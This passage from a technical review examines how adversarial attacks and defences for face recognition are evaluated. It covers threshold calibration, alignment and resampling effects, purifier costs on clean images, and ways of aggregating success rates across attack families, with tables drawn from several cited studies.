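Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the false match rates these thresholds produce by comparing 500 clean photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of portraits. The nominal rate is 1%.

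| Network | Inherited threshold | Correct for aligned crops | Correct for whole photographs | False match rate at inherited threshold, aligned | False match rate at inherited threshold, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

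The inherited thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops but clearly too low for whole photographs, except FaceNet's, which is too low for both. FFHQ has no identity labels, so a few of the pairs might show the same person. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 500 labelled people from CelebA-HQ. The false match rates there were 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs. Only FaceNet's confidence intervals for the two front ends overlapped.

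The researchers also reproduced two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, which transfer makeup onto a face so that it matches someone else. With whole photographs and the inherited thresholds, AMT-GAN succeeded 30.2% of the time and DiffAM 31.6%. Recalibrating the thresholds for whole photographs lowered the rates to 14.1% and 14.7% on the same images, so more than half of the apparent success came from the inherited thresholds.

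The DiffAM result needs some caution because the researchers obtained a success rate of only 31.6% with the released code, far below the published 75.79%. The original paper averages over five makeup styles and the code uses one by default, but averaging over all five closed only 15% of the gap. Their scoring agreed with DiffAM's to about one point per network on the same images, so the difference probably arises when the code generates the images. The halving therefore applies to the reproduction, and nobody knows how far the published figure would fall.

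Using the same thresholds has not made published results comparable. Two papers tested AMT-GAN on the same dataset with the same four thresholds, but reported attack success rates of 77.0% and 53.3% against IRSE50.

### The same images through a realistic front end

In their main experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues altered FFHQ photographs with MI-FGSM at a budget of 16 levels. They computed each attack on three of the four networks, tested it on the fourth, and averaged the four results, each from 1,000 photographs. They then scored the same files once with a plain resize and once with the realistic front end, using separate thresholds for each to give a false match rate of 1%.

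In this test, dodging success fell from 54.8% on whole photographs to 24.4% on aligned crops. With the inherited thresholds, the fall would have been 19.3 points instead of about 30, because those thresholds understate dodging most on whole photographs. A stronger attack by the same researchers, which concentrates the changes on the face, had a smaller drop in success, from 92.9% to 86.0%.

The obvious explanation is that cropping throws away part of the perturbation. To check this, the researchers added the steps of the realistic front end one at a time on 300 photographs, recalibrating the threshold after each:

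| Step added | Change in MI-FGSM success (points) |
|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 |
| Resampling at the scale and positions of the aligned crop | −26.6 |
| Rotation | −1.5 |
| Movement of the detected landmarks caused by the attack | +1.8 |

Most of the loss comes from resampling. When software shrinks a photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across, it calculates each new pixel from a small area of the original. Alignment moves and resizes those areas. MI-FGSM produces a fine pattern that works for the areas used during the attack, and the pattern loses much of its effect when those areas move.

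The attack pattern is sensitive to small shifts in where the image is sampled. With the scale and crop fixed, moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the small output image lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on IR152 from 66.0% to 10.5%. When the attack was restricted to a smoother pattern, computed on a 64-by-64 grid and then enlarged, the same shift lowered the success rate by an average of 1.2 points over the four networks, compared with 30.0 points for the ordinary attack.

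The rate for TIP-IM, which was designed for aligned crops, moved in the opposite direction, from 17.8% on whole photographs to 42.9% on aligned crops. A comparison on whole photographs therefore puts TIP-IM much further behind the other attacks than it should be.

The realistic front end, which uses aligned crops, also predicts the behaviour of a commercial system better than whole photographs do. On 99 photographs altered with MI-FGSM, dodging success on IR152 was 72.0% with whole photographs and 13.0% with aligned crops, compared with 13.1% on the commercial system Face++. The rates were further apart for the stronger attack, which succeeded on 72.0% of aligned crops and 61.6% of photographs on Face++.

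The 24.4% success rate does not show that alignment is a good defence, because the attack was prepared for a different front end. When the attack's calculations included the alignment step, MI-FGSM succeeded on 74.6% of aligned crops.

The fall is also specific to dodging. With properly calibrated thresholds, AMT-GAN's impersonation success was 1.3 points lower on aligned crops than on whole photographs, a difference within the margin of error, and DiffAM's was 8.1 points higher.

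### Why differences between success rates can mislead

Subtracting one success rate from another can understate the effect of a front end or a defence. The difference shrinks when the attack rarely or almost always succeeds, as the test of MI-FGSM at six budgets showed.

If a front end raises the similarity of every attacked pair by d and the threshold stays the same, dodging success falls by the share of pairs that were within d below the threshold. Few pairs are that close when the threshold is very low or very high, so the success rate changes little there.

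Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also measure the change in similarity itself. For each front end, they define a margin as the threshold minus the similarity between the altered photograph and its original. Dodging succeeds if the margin is positive. Let W stand for whole photographs and A for aligned crops. Switching from W to A changes the margin by

(τ_A − τ_W) − (cos_A − cos_W)

Without an attack both similarities are 1, so the margin changes by τ_A − τ_W. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift:

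Δcos = cos_W − cos_A

The thresholds cancel out. A negative value means the altered photograph is closer to its original after alignment, so the test on whole photographs overstated dodging.

Suppose a photograph's similarity to its original is 0.10 when whole and 0.32 when aligned, a shift of −0.22 from aligned to whole. With thresholds of about 0.2, the attack succeeds on the whole photograph and fails on the aligned one. If the similarities were −0.30 and −0.08, the shift would be the same, but the attack would succeed both times, so the success rate would not change.

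Across the six budgets, the largest drop in MI-FGSM's success rate between the two front ends was 8.2 times the smallest, while the largest average cosine shift was only 1.34 times the smallest. For TI-FGSM, a related attack with a smoother pattern, these ratios were 14.0 and 1.58.

A cosine shift of −0.22, however, might change the decision on most pairs or on none, depending on the threshold and on how similar the pairs were before the shift. Anyone who wants to know how often an attack will get past a border gate still needs the success rate.

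Averaging over networks can also hide large shifts. For the stronger attack on FFHQ, the shifts were −0.099, −0.060 and −0.030 on three networks and +0.136 on MobileFace. The average is only −0.013 because the increase on MobileFace nearly cancels the decreases on the other three.

The simple formula works only when the reference is the original photograph. With two different photographs of the same person, the clean similarity is below 1 and may itself change with the front end. The corresponding measure subtracts that change:

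Δcos = (cos_W − cos_A) for the attacked pair − (cos_W − cos_A) for the clean pair

The thresholds still cancel. The same calculation can measure a defence if W is the system without the defence and A is the system with it.

### Does the choice of face detector matter?

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that the choice of face detector can determine whether an attack works. They tested three dodging attacks (LowKey, TIP-IM and MI-FGSM) on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The tests covered eleven front-end settings, seven with different face detectors and four with different interpolation methods, which are the formulas for calculating new pixels when an image shrinks.

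The researchers computed the attacks on ArcFace and tested them on the same model, so the attacker knew everything about the recognition model and could be wrong only about the front end. For each setting, the researchers chose a threshold that gave a false match rate of 5%.

Almost every attack succeeded when the system used the same detector as the attacker. With a different one, the results for LowKey varied widely:

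| Attacker's detector | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 48% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 100% |

The largest fall was from 100% to 22%. The detectors draw different boxes around the face, and an attack computed on one crop may work less well on another. MTCNN and RetinaFace produce similar boxes, so attacks transfer easily between them. Differences in the boxes are only part of the explanation, though. For attacks made with Centerface, the overlap between boxes accounted for about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

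The thresholds also matter here. LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average similarity to their originals of 0.56 when the system used Dlib and 0.39 when it used OpenCV, so the attack had weakened more with Dlib. Its success rate was still higher with Dlib (96%, against 66% with OpenCV), probably because the Dlib crops had a much higher threshold.

Interpolation made little difference. For LowKey, the average similarity to the original stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 whichever methods the attacker and the system used. Oddly, MI-FGSM images made with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, had similarities of 0.87 to 0.99 to their originals. They failed even when the system used the same method, so the attack itself had gone wrong, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of switching methods.

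Parlayıcı and colleagues, by contrast, found that the detector hardly mattered. MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned crops was 24.4% with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace. They attribute the disagreement to alignment, which Croft and colleagues left out of their study. Alignment moves the facial landmarks to the same fixed positions whichever detector found them, which removes most of the difference between detectors. If a system only crops, all of that difference reaches the recognition model.

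This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between MTCNN and RetinaFace is weak support for it, because Croft and colleagues found those two detectors almost interchangeable even without alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues provide better evidence in another test, where they replaced their front end with InsightFace's complete detection and alignment software. Success rates on three newer networks changed by less than a point for an attack computed on whole photographs, and by up to 3.6 points for one computed with the alignment step included. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with aligned crops from Dlib, OpenCV or Centerface, which caused the largest losses.

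The two groups also found different effects when the attack itself shifts the detected face. Croft and colleagues' main results use the face region from the clean photograph. When they ran MTCNN again on the attacked images, the region moved slightly and LowKey became weaker, with its average similarity to the original rising from −0.58 to −0.30. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' experiments, a similar movement made dodging slightly easier. Croft and colleagues had computed their attacks for one exact crop, so any movement put the attack out of line with the crop. Parlayıcı and colleagues' attacks covered the whole photograph, and the movement mainly gave the recognition model a badly aligned face.

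### When a defence resizes the image

Many pre-processing defences resize the image. For example, a purifier may accept only 256 by 256 pixel images, while the recognition model takes 112 by 112 crops. The undefended system then resizes the photograph once, while the defended system may resize it two or three times. If the resizing moves the sampling positions, it can weaken the attack before the purifier runs.

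Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel can lower the success rate more than a recognised defence such as JPEG compression does. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests on whole photographs, this shift cut MI-FGSM's average success on the four networks from 54.6% to 13.9%. In a separate run, saving the images as JPEGs at quality 50 instead of 100 cut it only from 55.9% to 35.5%. A purifier that happened to shift the image by half a pixel could therefore appear to lower the rate by 40 points, even if it removed none of the perturbation.

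Running the defended system with the purifier switched off and every other step in place shows how much of the drop in attack success is due to the purifier. If attack success falls from 55% to 20% with resizing alone and to 15% with the purifier added, the purifier accounts for 5 of the 40 percentage points.

A defence can also lower dodging success by making all faces look more alike. If it blurs details that distinguish people, similarity scores rise both between strangers and between photographs of the same person. With the old threshold, fewer dodging attacks succeed, but the false match rate goes up. The defended system needs its own threshold, set on clean images that have passed through the defence. With the new threshold, the system may reject more genuine users.

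How much resizing appears to help a defence depends on the attacks in the test. The half-pixel shift lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 11.0 to 55.5 points, depending on the network, but lowered the stronger, smoother attack's rate by at most 3.5. A defence that only resizes can therefore look effective against finely patterned gradient attacks but do almost nothing against smoother ones.

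## What does a defence cost on images nobody has attacked?

A defence can reduce an attack's success rate to 0% and still make the system useless. Suppose a pre-processing step replaces every photograph, probe and reference alike, with the same blurred face. All embeddings are then identical, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 1. Dodging success is 0%, but the system also accepts every stranger. If the step instead replaces every probe with random noise that resembles no enrolled face, impersonation success is 0%, but the system also rejects every genuine user.

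Both failures show up once the evaluator resets the threshold with the defence in place. Suppose the target false match rate is 0.1%. With the blurred face, every pair scores 1, so only a threshold above 1 keeps strangers out, and it also rejects all genuine users. With noise, the similarity does not depend on whether the two photographs show the same person, so a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers also accepts only 0.1% of genuine users.

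| Defence and threshold | Dodging success | Impersonation success | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same face, old threshold | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Same face, reset threshold | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Noise, old threshold | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |
| Noise, reset threshold | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Even after the reset, the noise keeps impersonation success down to 0.1%, so the defence would look excellent in a paper that tested only impersonation. An evaluation therefore needs to report dodging success, impersonation success and the false non-match rate on clean images, all at the same reset threshold. Researchers often skip the reset. Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no earlier work on facial privacy that reports the false match rate its copied thresholds actually produce.

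*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) states the requirement formally for image classifiers. If c is the classifier, P the purifier, x a clean image and x′ its attacked version, a good purifier satisfies both c(P(x′)) = c(x) and c(P(x)) = c(x). A purifier that outputs the same image for every input fails the second condition on most images.

The face test in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* has no equivalent of that second condition. It covers only impersonation, so noise would pass every time and beat the purifier's 86.8% on ArcFace. The paper does report the loss of accuracy on unattacked images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, where one classifier's accuracy falls from 80.55% to 77.63%. That drop is a poor guide to the loss on faces, because a change too small to make an image look like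 a different category may still make one person look like another.

### Trading clean errors for attack success

Most defences have a setting for how strongly they alter the image, and a stronger setting removes more of the face along with the perturbation. ImageNet tests of the same purifier illustrate this on 500 photographs under a PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels. The strength setting is how far into the diffusion process, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the purifier adds noise before removing it.

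| Purification strength | 20 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 81.2% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 43.4% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

Going from 20 to 100 gains 16 points under attack and loses none on clean images. Going from 200 to 250 gains 2.0 points under attack but loses 2.6 on clean images. If all errors are equally bad, that last increase is worthwhile only when more than about 57% of the images are attacked. The break-even point is uncertain with 500 photographs, but few real systems face anything like that share of attacks.

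Raising the similarity threshold involves a similar trade-off, but leaves the image unchanged. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) found that a higher threshold made the attack less successful but sharply reduced the share of genuine users accepted. If a purifier is tested at a higher threshold than the undefended system, some of its measured protection therefore comes from the threshold.

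Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, compared their defence, IWMF-Diff, with DiffPure at the same error on unattacked images. IWMF-Diff picks three-by-three-pixel windows of the image at random, replaces all nine pixels in each with their average, and then restores detail with a diffusion model. They tested both defences on 500 attacked photographs of 50 people, where the attacker's goal was impersonation.

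| Defence | Threshold | Clean false non-match rate | FGSM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.28% | 100% | 100% |
| DiffPure | 0.712 | 5.00% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| IWMF-Diff | 0.635 | 3.22% | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| IWMF-Diff, at DiffPure's clean error | not stated | 5.00% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

DiffPure looks slightly better than IWMF-Diff against PGD at its own threshold, but IWMF-Diff is better against both attacks when the two defences have equal clean error. The difference on PGD is two to four photographs, so the reversal is weak evidence about these two defences, but it shows why their clean error has to be equal before anyone ranks them.

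Wang and colleagues set each separate threshold where the false non-match rate on clean images equalled the success rate of one attack, SGADV. An operator does not know in advance which attack to use for this, and the method does not hold the false match rate among ordinary strangers at a fixed value.

They also conclude that their defences preserve accuracy, because the area under the curve of true accept rate against false match rate fell by at most 0.0035. But at the thresholds in the table, the share of genuine attempts rejected rose from one in 357 to one in 31. The area covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so it can stay almost the same even when errors at the threshold in use increase many times over.

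Adding the diffusion step to the filter roughly halved the clean false non-match rate, from 6.36% to 3.22%. It also raised the success rate of DI²-FGSM, an attack method designed to transfer between models, from 4.6% to 28.5%. Part of that rise may come from the lower threshold used with the diffusion step. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same kind of trade-off for denoising defences on two face datasets, and attributes it to the use of a single denoising method against very different perturbations.

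### Cleaning one photograph or both

Wang and colleagues clean every probe but not the enrolled photographs, so an operator can add the defence without changing the database. *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, applies its defences to both the probe and the enrolled photograph, and the two designs can produce opposite errors.

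Cleaning often leaves a mark of its own, such as a softer texture, which shifts all embeddings in a similar direction. Suppose the shift is identical for everyone, perpendicular to the part of the embedding that represents identity, and β times as long. A pair with cosine similarity c before cleaning then has a similarity of

c / √(1 + β²) if the system cleans only the probe

(c + β²) / (1 + β²) if it cleans both

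Cleaning only the probe pulls positive similarities towards zero, because the probe now has a feature that the reference lacks. Cleaning both gives the photographs something in common and pushes the similarity up. With β = 0.5:

| Pair | No cleaning | Probe cleaned | Both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Different people | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

At a threshold of 0.30, the system decides both pairs correctly without cleaning. It rejects the genuine user when only the probe is cleaned, and accepts the stranger when both images are cleaned. An impersonation test at the old threshold would therefore make cleaning only the probe look better than it is, and a dodging test would do the same for cleaning both.

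A new threshold fixes the problem in this example because the genuine pair still scores higher than the stranger. It would not help if the defence had removed the details that tell people apart. Resetting the threshold therefore distinguishes a harmless shift in scores from a real loss of accuracy.

The operator can clean the enrolled images only if the system has kept the original photographs, because their embeddings must be computed again after cleaning. Cleaning only the probe does not protect against an enrolled photograph that someone altered before submitting it.

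### Cleaning every image or only suspicious ones

FaceGuard, from 2020, is an early example of a defence that purifies only the probes its detector flags, to spare ordinary photographs. Deb and colleagues tested it on 484,514 genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with ArcFace's threshold fixed at 0.36:

| Defence | Genuine pairs accepted, clean | Genuine pairs accepted, under attack |
|---|---|---|
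| None | 99.82% | 34.27% |
| Feature Distillation (based on JPEG) | 94.64% | 41.77% |
| A-VAE (learned purifier) | 93.71% | 51.99% |
| NRP (learned purifier) | 97.54% | 61.44% |
| FaceGuard | 99.81% | 77.46% |

The three older defences raised the clean false non-match rate from 0.18% to between 2.46% and 6.29%. FaceGuard raised it to 0.19%. If f is the share of clean probes that the detector flags, the clean false non-match rate is

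(1 − f) · e₀ + f · e₁

where e₀ is the error rate on unflagged probes and e₁ the error rate on flagged ones after purification. FaceGuard wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs, so f was 0.31%. Even a purifier that ruined every one of them would have added only about 0.3 points, provided those photographs appeared in pairs about as often as the others. The cost is unevenly spread, however, since the wrongly flagged faces tended to be in extreme poses.

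The small loss of performance on clean images is therefore evidence that the detector is good, but little evidence of how well the purifier works. The attack results are a better test of the purifier. The detector missed only 46 of 54,984 attacked images, so nearly all of the 22.5% of attacked pairs that still failed to match had gone through the purifier.

Deb and colleagues tested only genuine pairs, so a purifier that turned every photograph into the same face would score 100% in both columns of their table. They label the results as acceptance at a 0.1% false match rate, but that is ArcFace's rate without the purifier. The detector flags so few ordinary photographs that the overall false match rate on clean images could rise to about 0.4% at most, but the rate among flagged photographs could be much higher. If purified faces tend to look alike, a stranger might improve his chances of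 being accepted by altering his photograph just enough to set off the detector.

A system of this kind compares either an untouched probe or a purified one, and each type of comparison needs its own threshold. Kilany and Mahfouz include the flagged-only design in their definition of purification, but Wang and colleagues use the word for a method that alters every probe. Two methods called "purification" may therefore reduce accuracy on unattacked images by very different amounts, even if the purifiers are equally good.

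### Four simple filters at the University of Turku

Mahmoudifar's thesis reports results on clean and attacked images for four filters that need no training. The undefended system detects and aligns the face with MTCNN and compares embeddings from InceptionResnetV1, a network trained on the VGGFace2 dataset. Its threshold, 0.227, is the value at which the false match rate and false non-match rate were equal on a separate validation set. On 3,789 clean test pairs, these rates were 8.28% and 8.29% respectively, both very high for a security system. At a false match rate of 1%, the system would have rejected 17.9% of genuine pairs.

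For the attacks, Mahmoudifar selected 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs that the system had decided correctly, and altered one aligned crop in each pair. The largest budget was 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. At that budget and with no filter, the two kinds of pair gave quite different results:

| Attack | Dodging success (genuine pairs) | Impersonation success (impostor pairs) |
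|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.5% | 72.0% |
| PGD (seven steps) | 49.5% | 82.5% |

Mahmoudifar suggests that genuine pairs may have been further from the threshold than impostor pairs. The averages support this, with genuine pairs 0.38 above the threshold and impostor pairs 0.24 below it. A stricter threshold would narrow or reverse the difference.

The next table gives the results with each filter, all at the same threshold. Mahmoudifar computed the attacks on the recognition network alone, without taking the filters into account, and filtered the images afterwards.

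| Filter | Clean false match rate | Clean false non-match rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 34.0% | 66.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.0% | 0% | 99.5% | 59.25% | 40.25% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 4 bits | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 51.75% | 47.25% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 0.5% | 0% | 99.75% | 50.75% | 49.0% |

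JPEG also did best against FGSM, cutting its success from 55.75% to 33.0%. Mahmoudifar concludes that JPEG offers the best trade-off and that the median filter preserves clean accuracy slightly better. The second conclusion is weak, because the two filters differ by one pair out of 400. The undefended system's clean error rate is zero only because Mahmoudifar left out every pair it got wrong. On the full test set it would be about 8%.

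The filters may remove a little identity detail from clean images. All four lowered the average similarity of genuine pairs and raised that of impostor pairs, whereas a uniform shift from cleaning both photographs would have raised both averages. The changes are small, at most 0.01, but they bring the two groups closer together, and a new threshold cannot undo that.

In every row of the table, accuracy under attack and attack success add up to clean accuracy. The success rate therefore leaves out any pair that the filter had already caused the system to misjudge without an attack. With JPEG, the system made the wrong decision on 40.75% of attacked pairs, half a percentage point more than the stated success rate.

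That half-point is minor here, but the same calculation would give the blurred-face defence a perfect score of 0% attack success, because it would accept all 400 pairs with or without an attack. Its accuracy would be 50% in both cases. Under attack, that would beat the undefended system's 34.0% and nearly equal the median filter's 50.75%. Only clean accuracy, 50% against the median filter's 99.75%, would show that the blurred-face defence was useless.

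Mahmoudifar also combines genuine and impostor pairs in the attack results for the filters. PGD succeeded on 264 pairs without a filter (99 by dodging and 165 by impersonation) and on 161 pairs with JPEG. If all 161 were impersonations, JPEG stopped every dodge but hardly any impersonations. But the 161 could also include most of the original dodges. Someone choosing a filter for a phone lock would need to know how many were impersonations.

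## What does an average over attack families show and hide?

A defence can work well against one kind of attack and badly against another, so ranking defences requires combining several success rates into one number. Using the highest rate instead of the average, or counting the pairs of photographs on which at least one attack succeeds, can change which defence ranks first.

### The attacker behind each number

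Suppose a researcher runs K attack families on the same N pairs. Let zᵢₖ equal 1 if family k succeeds on pair i and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate of family k is then

ASRₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ zᵢₖ

The family mean gives every family the same weight:

family mean = (1/K) · Σₖ ASRₖ

It is the chance of success for an attacker who picks a family at random before each attempt.

The worst-family rate is the highest of the K rates:

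worst-family rate = maxₖ ASRₖ

The highest success rate of any single attack family applies to an attacker who finds out which family works best on the system overall and uses it every time. Someone who sells one ready-made attack tool to many customers is in roughly this position, because the same tool has to work on all the customers' photographs.

The per-pair worst case counts a pair once if any family succeeds on it:

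per-pair worst case = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₖ zᵢₖ

Here the attacker uses whichever attack works on the particular photograph. He might try them all on his own copy of the system, or the real system might allow another try after a failure. Locking a phone after a few failed attempts makes the second method harder but doesn't affect the first.

For any set of results,

family mean ≤ worst-family rate ≤ per-pair worst case ≤ the smaller of 100% and the sum of the rates

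An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, which proves the first inequality. The second holds because every pair that the family with the highest rate defeats also counts towards the per-pair worst case, which may include other pairs. The last inequality holds because the per-pair worst case counts each defeated pair once, while the sum counts it once for every family that defeats it. The per-pair worst case is also a share of the pairs, so it cannot exceed 100%.

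The proof requires every family to attack the same pairs, so dodging and impersonation need separate summaries.

### How the three numbers can disagree

Suppose a researcher tests two defences against FGSM, a makeup attack and an attack that warps the shape of the face.

| Defence | FGSM | Makeup | Warping | Family mean | Worst-family rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 30% | 12% | 30% |
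| B | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

A has the lower mean, but B has the lower worst-family rate. If attackers choose a family at random, 12 attempts in 100 succeed against A and 14 against B. If they learn that warping works best on A and use only that, 30 in 100 succeed.

The per-pair worst case depends on whether the attacks defeat the same pairs, which the table does not show. Suppose there are 100 pairs. If the 2 pairs that FGSM defeats and the 4 that makeup defeats are all among the 30 that warping defeats, A's per-pair worst case is 30%. If no pair fails under more than one attack, it is 36%. B's can range from 14%, if all three attacks defeat the same 14 pairs, to 42%, if they defeat 42 different ones.

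| How the failures overlap | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | 30% | 14% |
| Independent | 34.1% | 36.4% |
| Disjoint | 36% | 42% |

If A's failures are nested and B's are disjoint, the per-pair worst case is 30% for A and 42% for B, so A is again the better defence. If both are nested, B is much better.

In practice, some pairs usually fail under more than one family. Pairs whose similarity is already close to the threshold are easy for any attack to push across it, and pairs that the defended system gets wrong without an attack will mostly fail under every family. The overlap is smaller if the families exploit different weaknesses, such as when one changes the texture around the eyes and another moves the outline of the jaw.

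Most papers publish only the success rate of each attack, so readers can only calculate bounds on the per-pair worst case, which is the share of pairs on which at least one attack succeeds. With JPEG compression, Mahmoudifar's FGSM attack succeeded on 33.0% of 400 pairs and PGD on 40.25% of the same pairs. The mean is 36.6%, and the per-pair worst case is between 40.25% and 73.25%. It is probably near the lower end because the two attacks work in much the same way, but confirming this would require the decision on each pair.

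The worst family's rate can also be further above the mean when there are more families, up to K times the mean for K families. For example, a mean of 12% allows a worst-family rate of up to 36% with three families and up to 72% with six.

The worst-family rate also hides differences in the other families. If the success rates of FGSM and makeup attacks against A rose from 2% and 4% to 29% each, the defence would be much worse, but its worst-family rate would still be 30%.

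### Counting attacks or counting families

Suppose the researcher runs FGSM at three budgets, obtains 2% each time against A, and lists these as three attacks. A's rates are now 2%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 30%, and their mean falls from 12% to 8% although the defence has not changed. B's mean stays at 14% if its three FGSM rates are all 14%, so A's lead grows from 2 percentage points to 6. If the researcher had instead listed three versions of the warping attack at 30% each, A's mean would have been 19.2% and B would have had the lower mean.

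Repeated entries like these do not change the worst-family rate. They also do not change the per-pair worst case if all versions defeat the same pairs.

Results for one attack at three budgets are better treated as three points on a curve of attack success against budget, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should use the whole curve. An evaluator who needs one number per family can read it from each defence's curve at the same budget.

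The frequency detector tested by Lorenz and colleagues shows how much an average can depend on how attacks are counted. On CIFAR-10, FGSM, BIM (an iterated version of FGSM), PGD and AutoAttack all had a success rate of 0% under detection, while the two minimum-change attacks, Carlini & Wagner and DeepFool, reached 42.67% and 53.33%.

| Method of combining the six rates | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of all six attacks | 16.0% |
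| Average of two families, using the average rate within each | 24.0% |
| Average of two families, using the highest rate within each | 26.7% |
| Highest rate of any attack | 53.3% |

The average over six attacks is low mainly because four of them are similar and leave similar traces. Adding another variant of PGD would probably lower it further.

Grouping attacks into families reduces this problem, but someone has to decide which attacks belong together. AutoAttack is hard to place because it mostly behaves like PGD, but one of its four components also searches for small changes. Choosing the families before seeing the results at least prevents a researcher from picking the grouping that makes the defence look best.

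### Several attacks under one threat model

A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Suppose it allows a dodger to change each pixel by at most 8 levels. A pair is unsafe if any such change makes the match fail. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM are three ways of searching for such a change. If PGD finds one and FGSM doesn't, the pair is still unsafe.

Averaging makes little sense in this case. If PGD succeeds on 40% of pairs and the researcher adds a random-noise attack that never succeeds, the average falls to 20%, although the attacker can still use PGD. Researchers therefore usually pool the results pair by pair, with the same calculation as in the per-pair worst case. For dodging, the pooled rate is

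ASR (pooled dodging) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[minₖ s(x′ᵢₖ, rᵢ) < τ]

where x′ᵢₖ is the image that attack k produces for pair i. For each pair, the researcher keeps the lowest similarity that any attack reached and checks whether it is below the threshold. For impersonation, she keeps the highest similarity and checks whether it reaches the threshold.

The minimum over attacks has to be taken for each pair before summing over pairs. Calculating each attack's success rate and then taking the highest gives the result of the best single attack. That can be lower than the share of pairs defeated by at least one attack, because it leaves out pairs that only the other attacks defeat.

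Adding an attack can raise the pooled rate but cannot lower it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) applies the same rule to image classifiers, counting an image as robust only if every attack in a set fails on it.

The set used in that work is AutoAttack, which consists of two versions of PGD with different loss functions, FAB, which searches for small successful changes, and Square, which needs no gradients. Lorenz and colleagues explain that its standard mode runs the four attacks in order, trying each one only on images for which all earlier attacks failed. If the defence always gives the same answer to the same image, this produces the same pooled rate as running all four on every image, in less computing time.

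Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), they tested 49 deterministic defences with it, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Pooling the attacks may not explain all of this, since the individual attacks may also have been stronger than those in the original papers.

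Pooling works less well with a randomised defence. Suppose a defence has a 2% chance of rejecting a genuine pair each time someone submits it, with or without an attack. If a researcher runs ten attacks that do nothing and pools the results, about 18% of pairs will fail at least once, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰ is 0.183. A dodger who needs only one failed match in ten tries would have that chance of success, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the attacks. Submitting each clean pair ten times and pooling the results the same way gives a fair baseline.

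### Pooling attackers with different permissions

Attack families often belong to different threat models. One attacker may be able to edit an image file but not change what a camera sees, while another can wear patterned spectacles but has no access to the file. Pooling the results of both attacks models someone who can do both and chooses the better method for each photograph. That model is reasonable for a person who uploads a selfie to open a bank account, but it would overstate the danger from most travellers at a border gate, where the gate's camera takes the photograph.

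Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set out the definitions that later work builds on. Let S be a set of permitted changes, and R(S) the error rate against an attacker who finds the worst change in S for every input. For n such sets,

average risk = (1/n) · Σᵢ R(Sᵢ)

maximum risk = R(S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

The symbol ∪ means the attacker may use a change from any of the sets. The attacker makes a new choice for each input, so maximum risk corresponds to the per-pair worst case. Tramèr and Boneh consider average risk the clearest way to show trade-offs between attack types, but they consider maximum risk more natural for security.

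They also proved that such trade-offs can be unavoidable. In their example, a classifier must guess whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong clue, which is usually right, and many weak clues, which are useful only together. An attacker who can change every clue by a small amount (an ℓ∞ limit) can reverse the combined evidence of the weak clues but cannot flip the strong one. If the limit is instead on the total change across all clues (an ℓ1 limit), the attacker can flip the strong clue but cannot move all the weak ones far enough to reverse their combined evidence.

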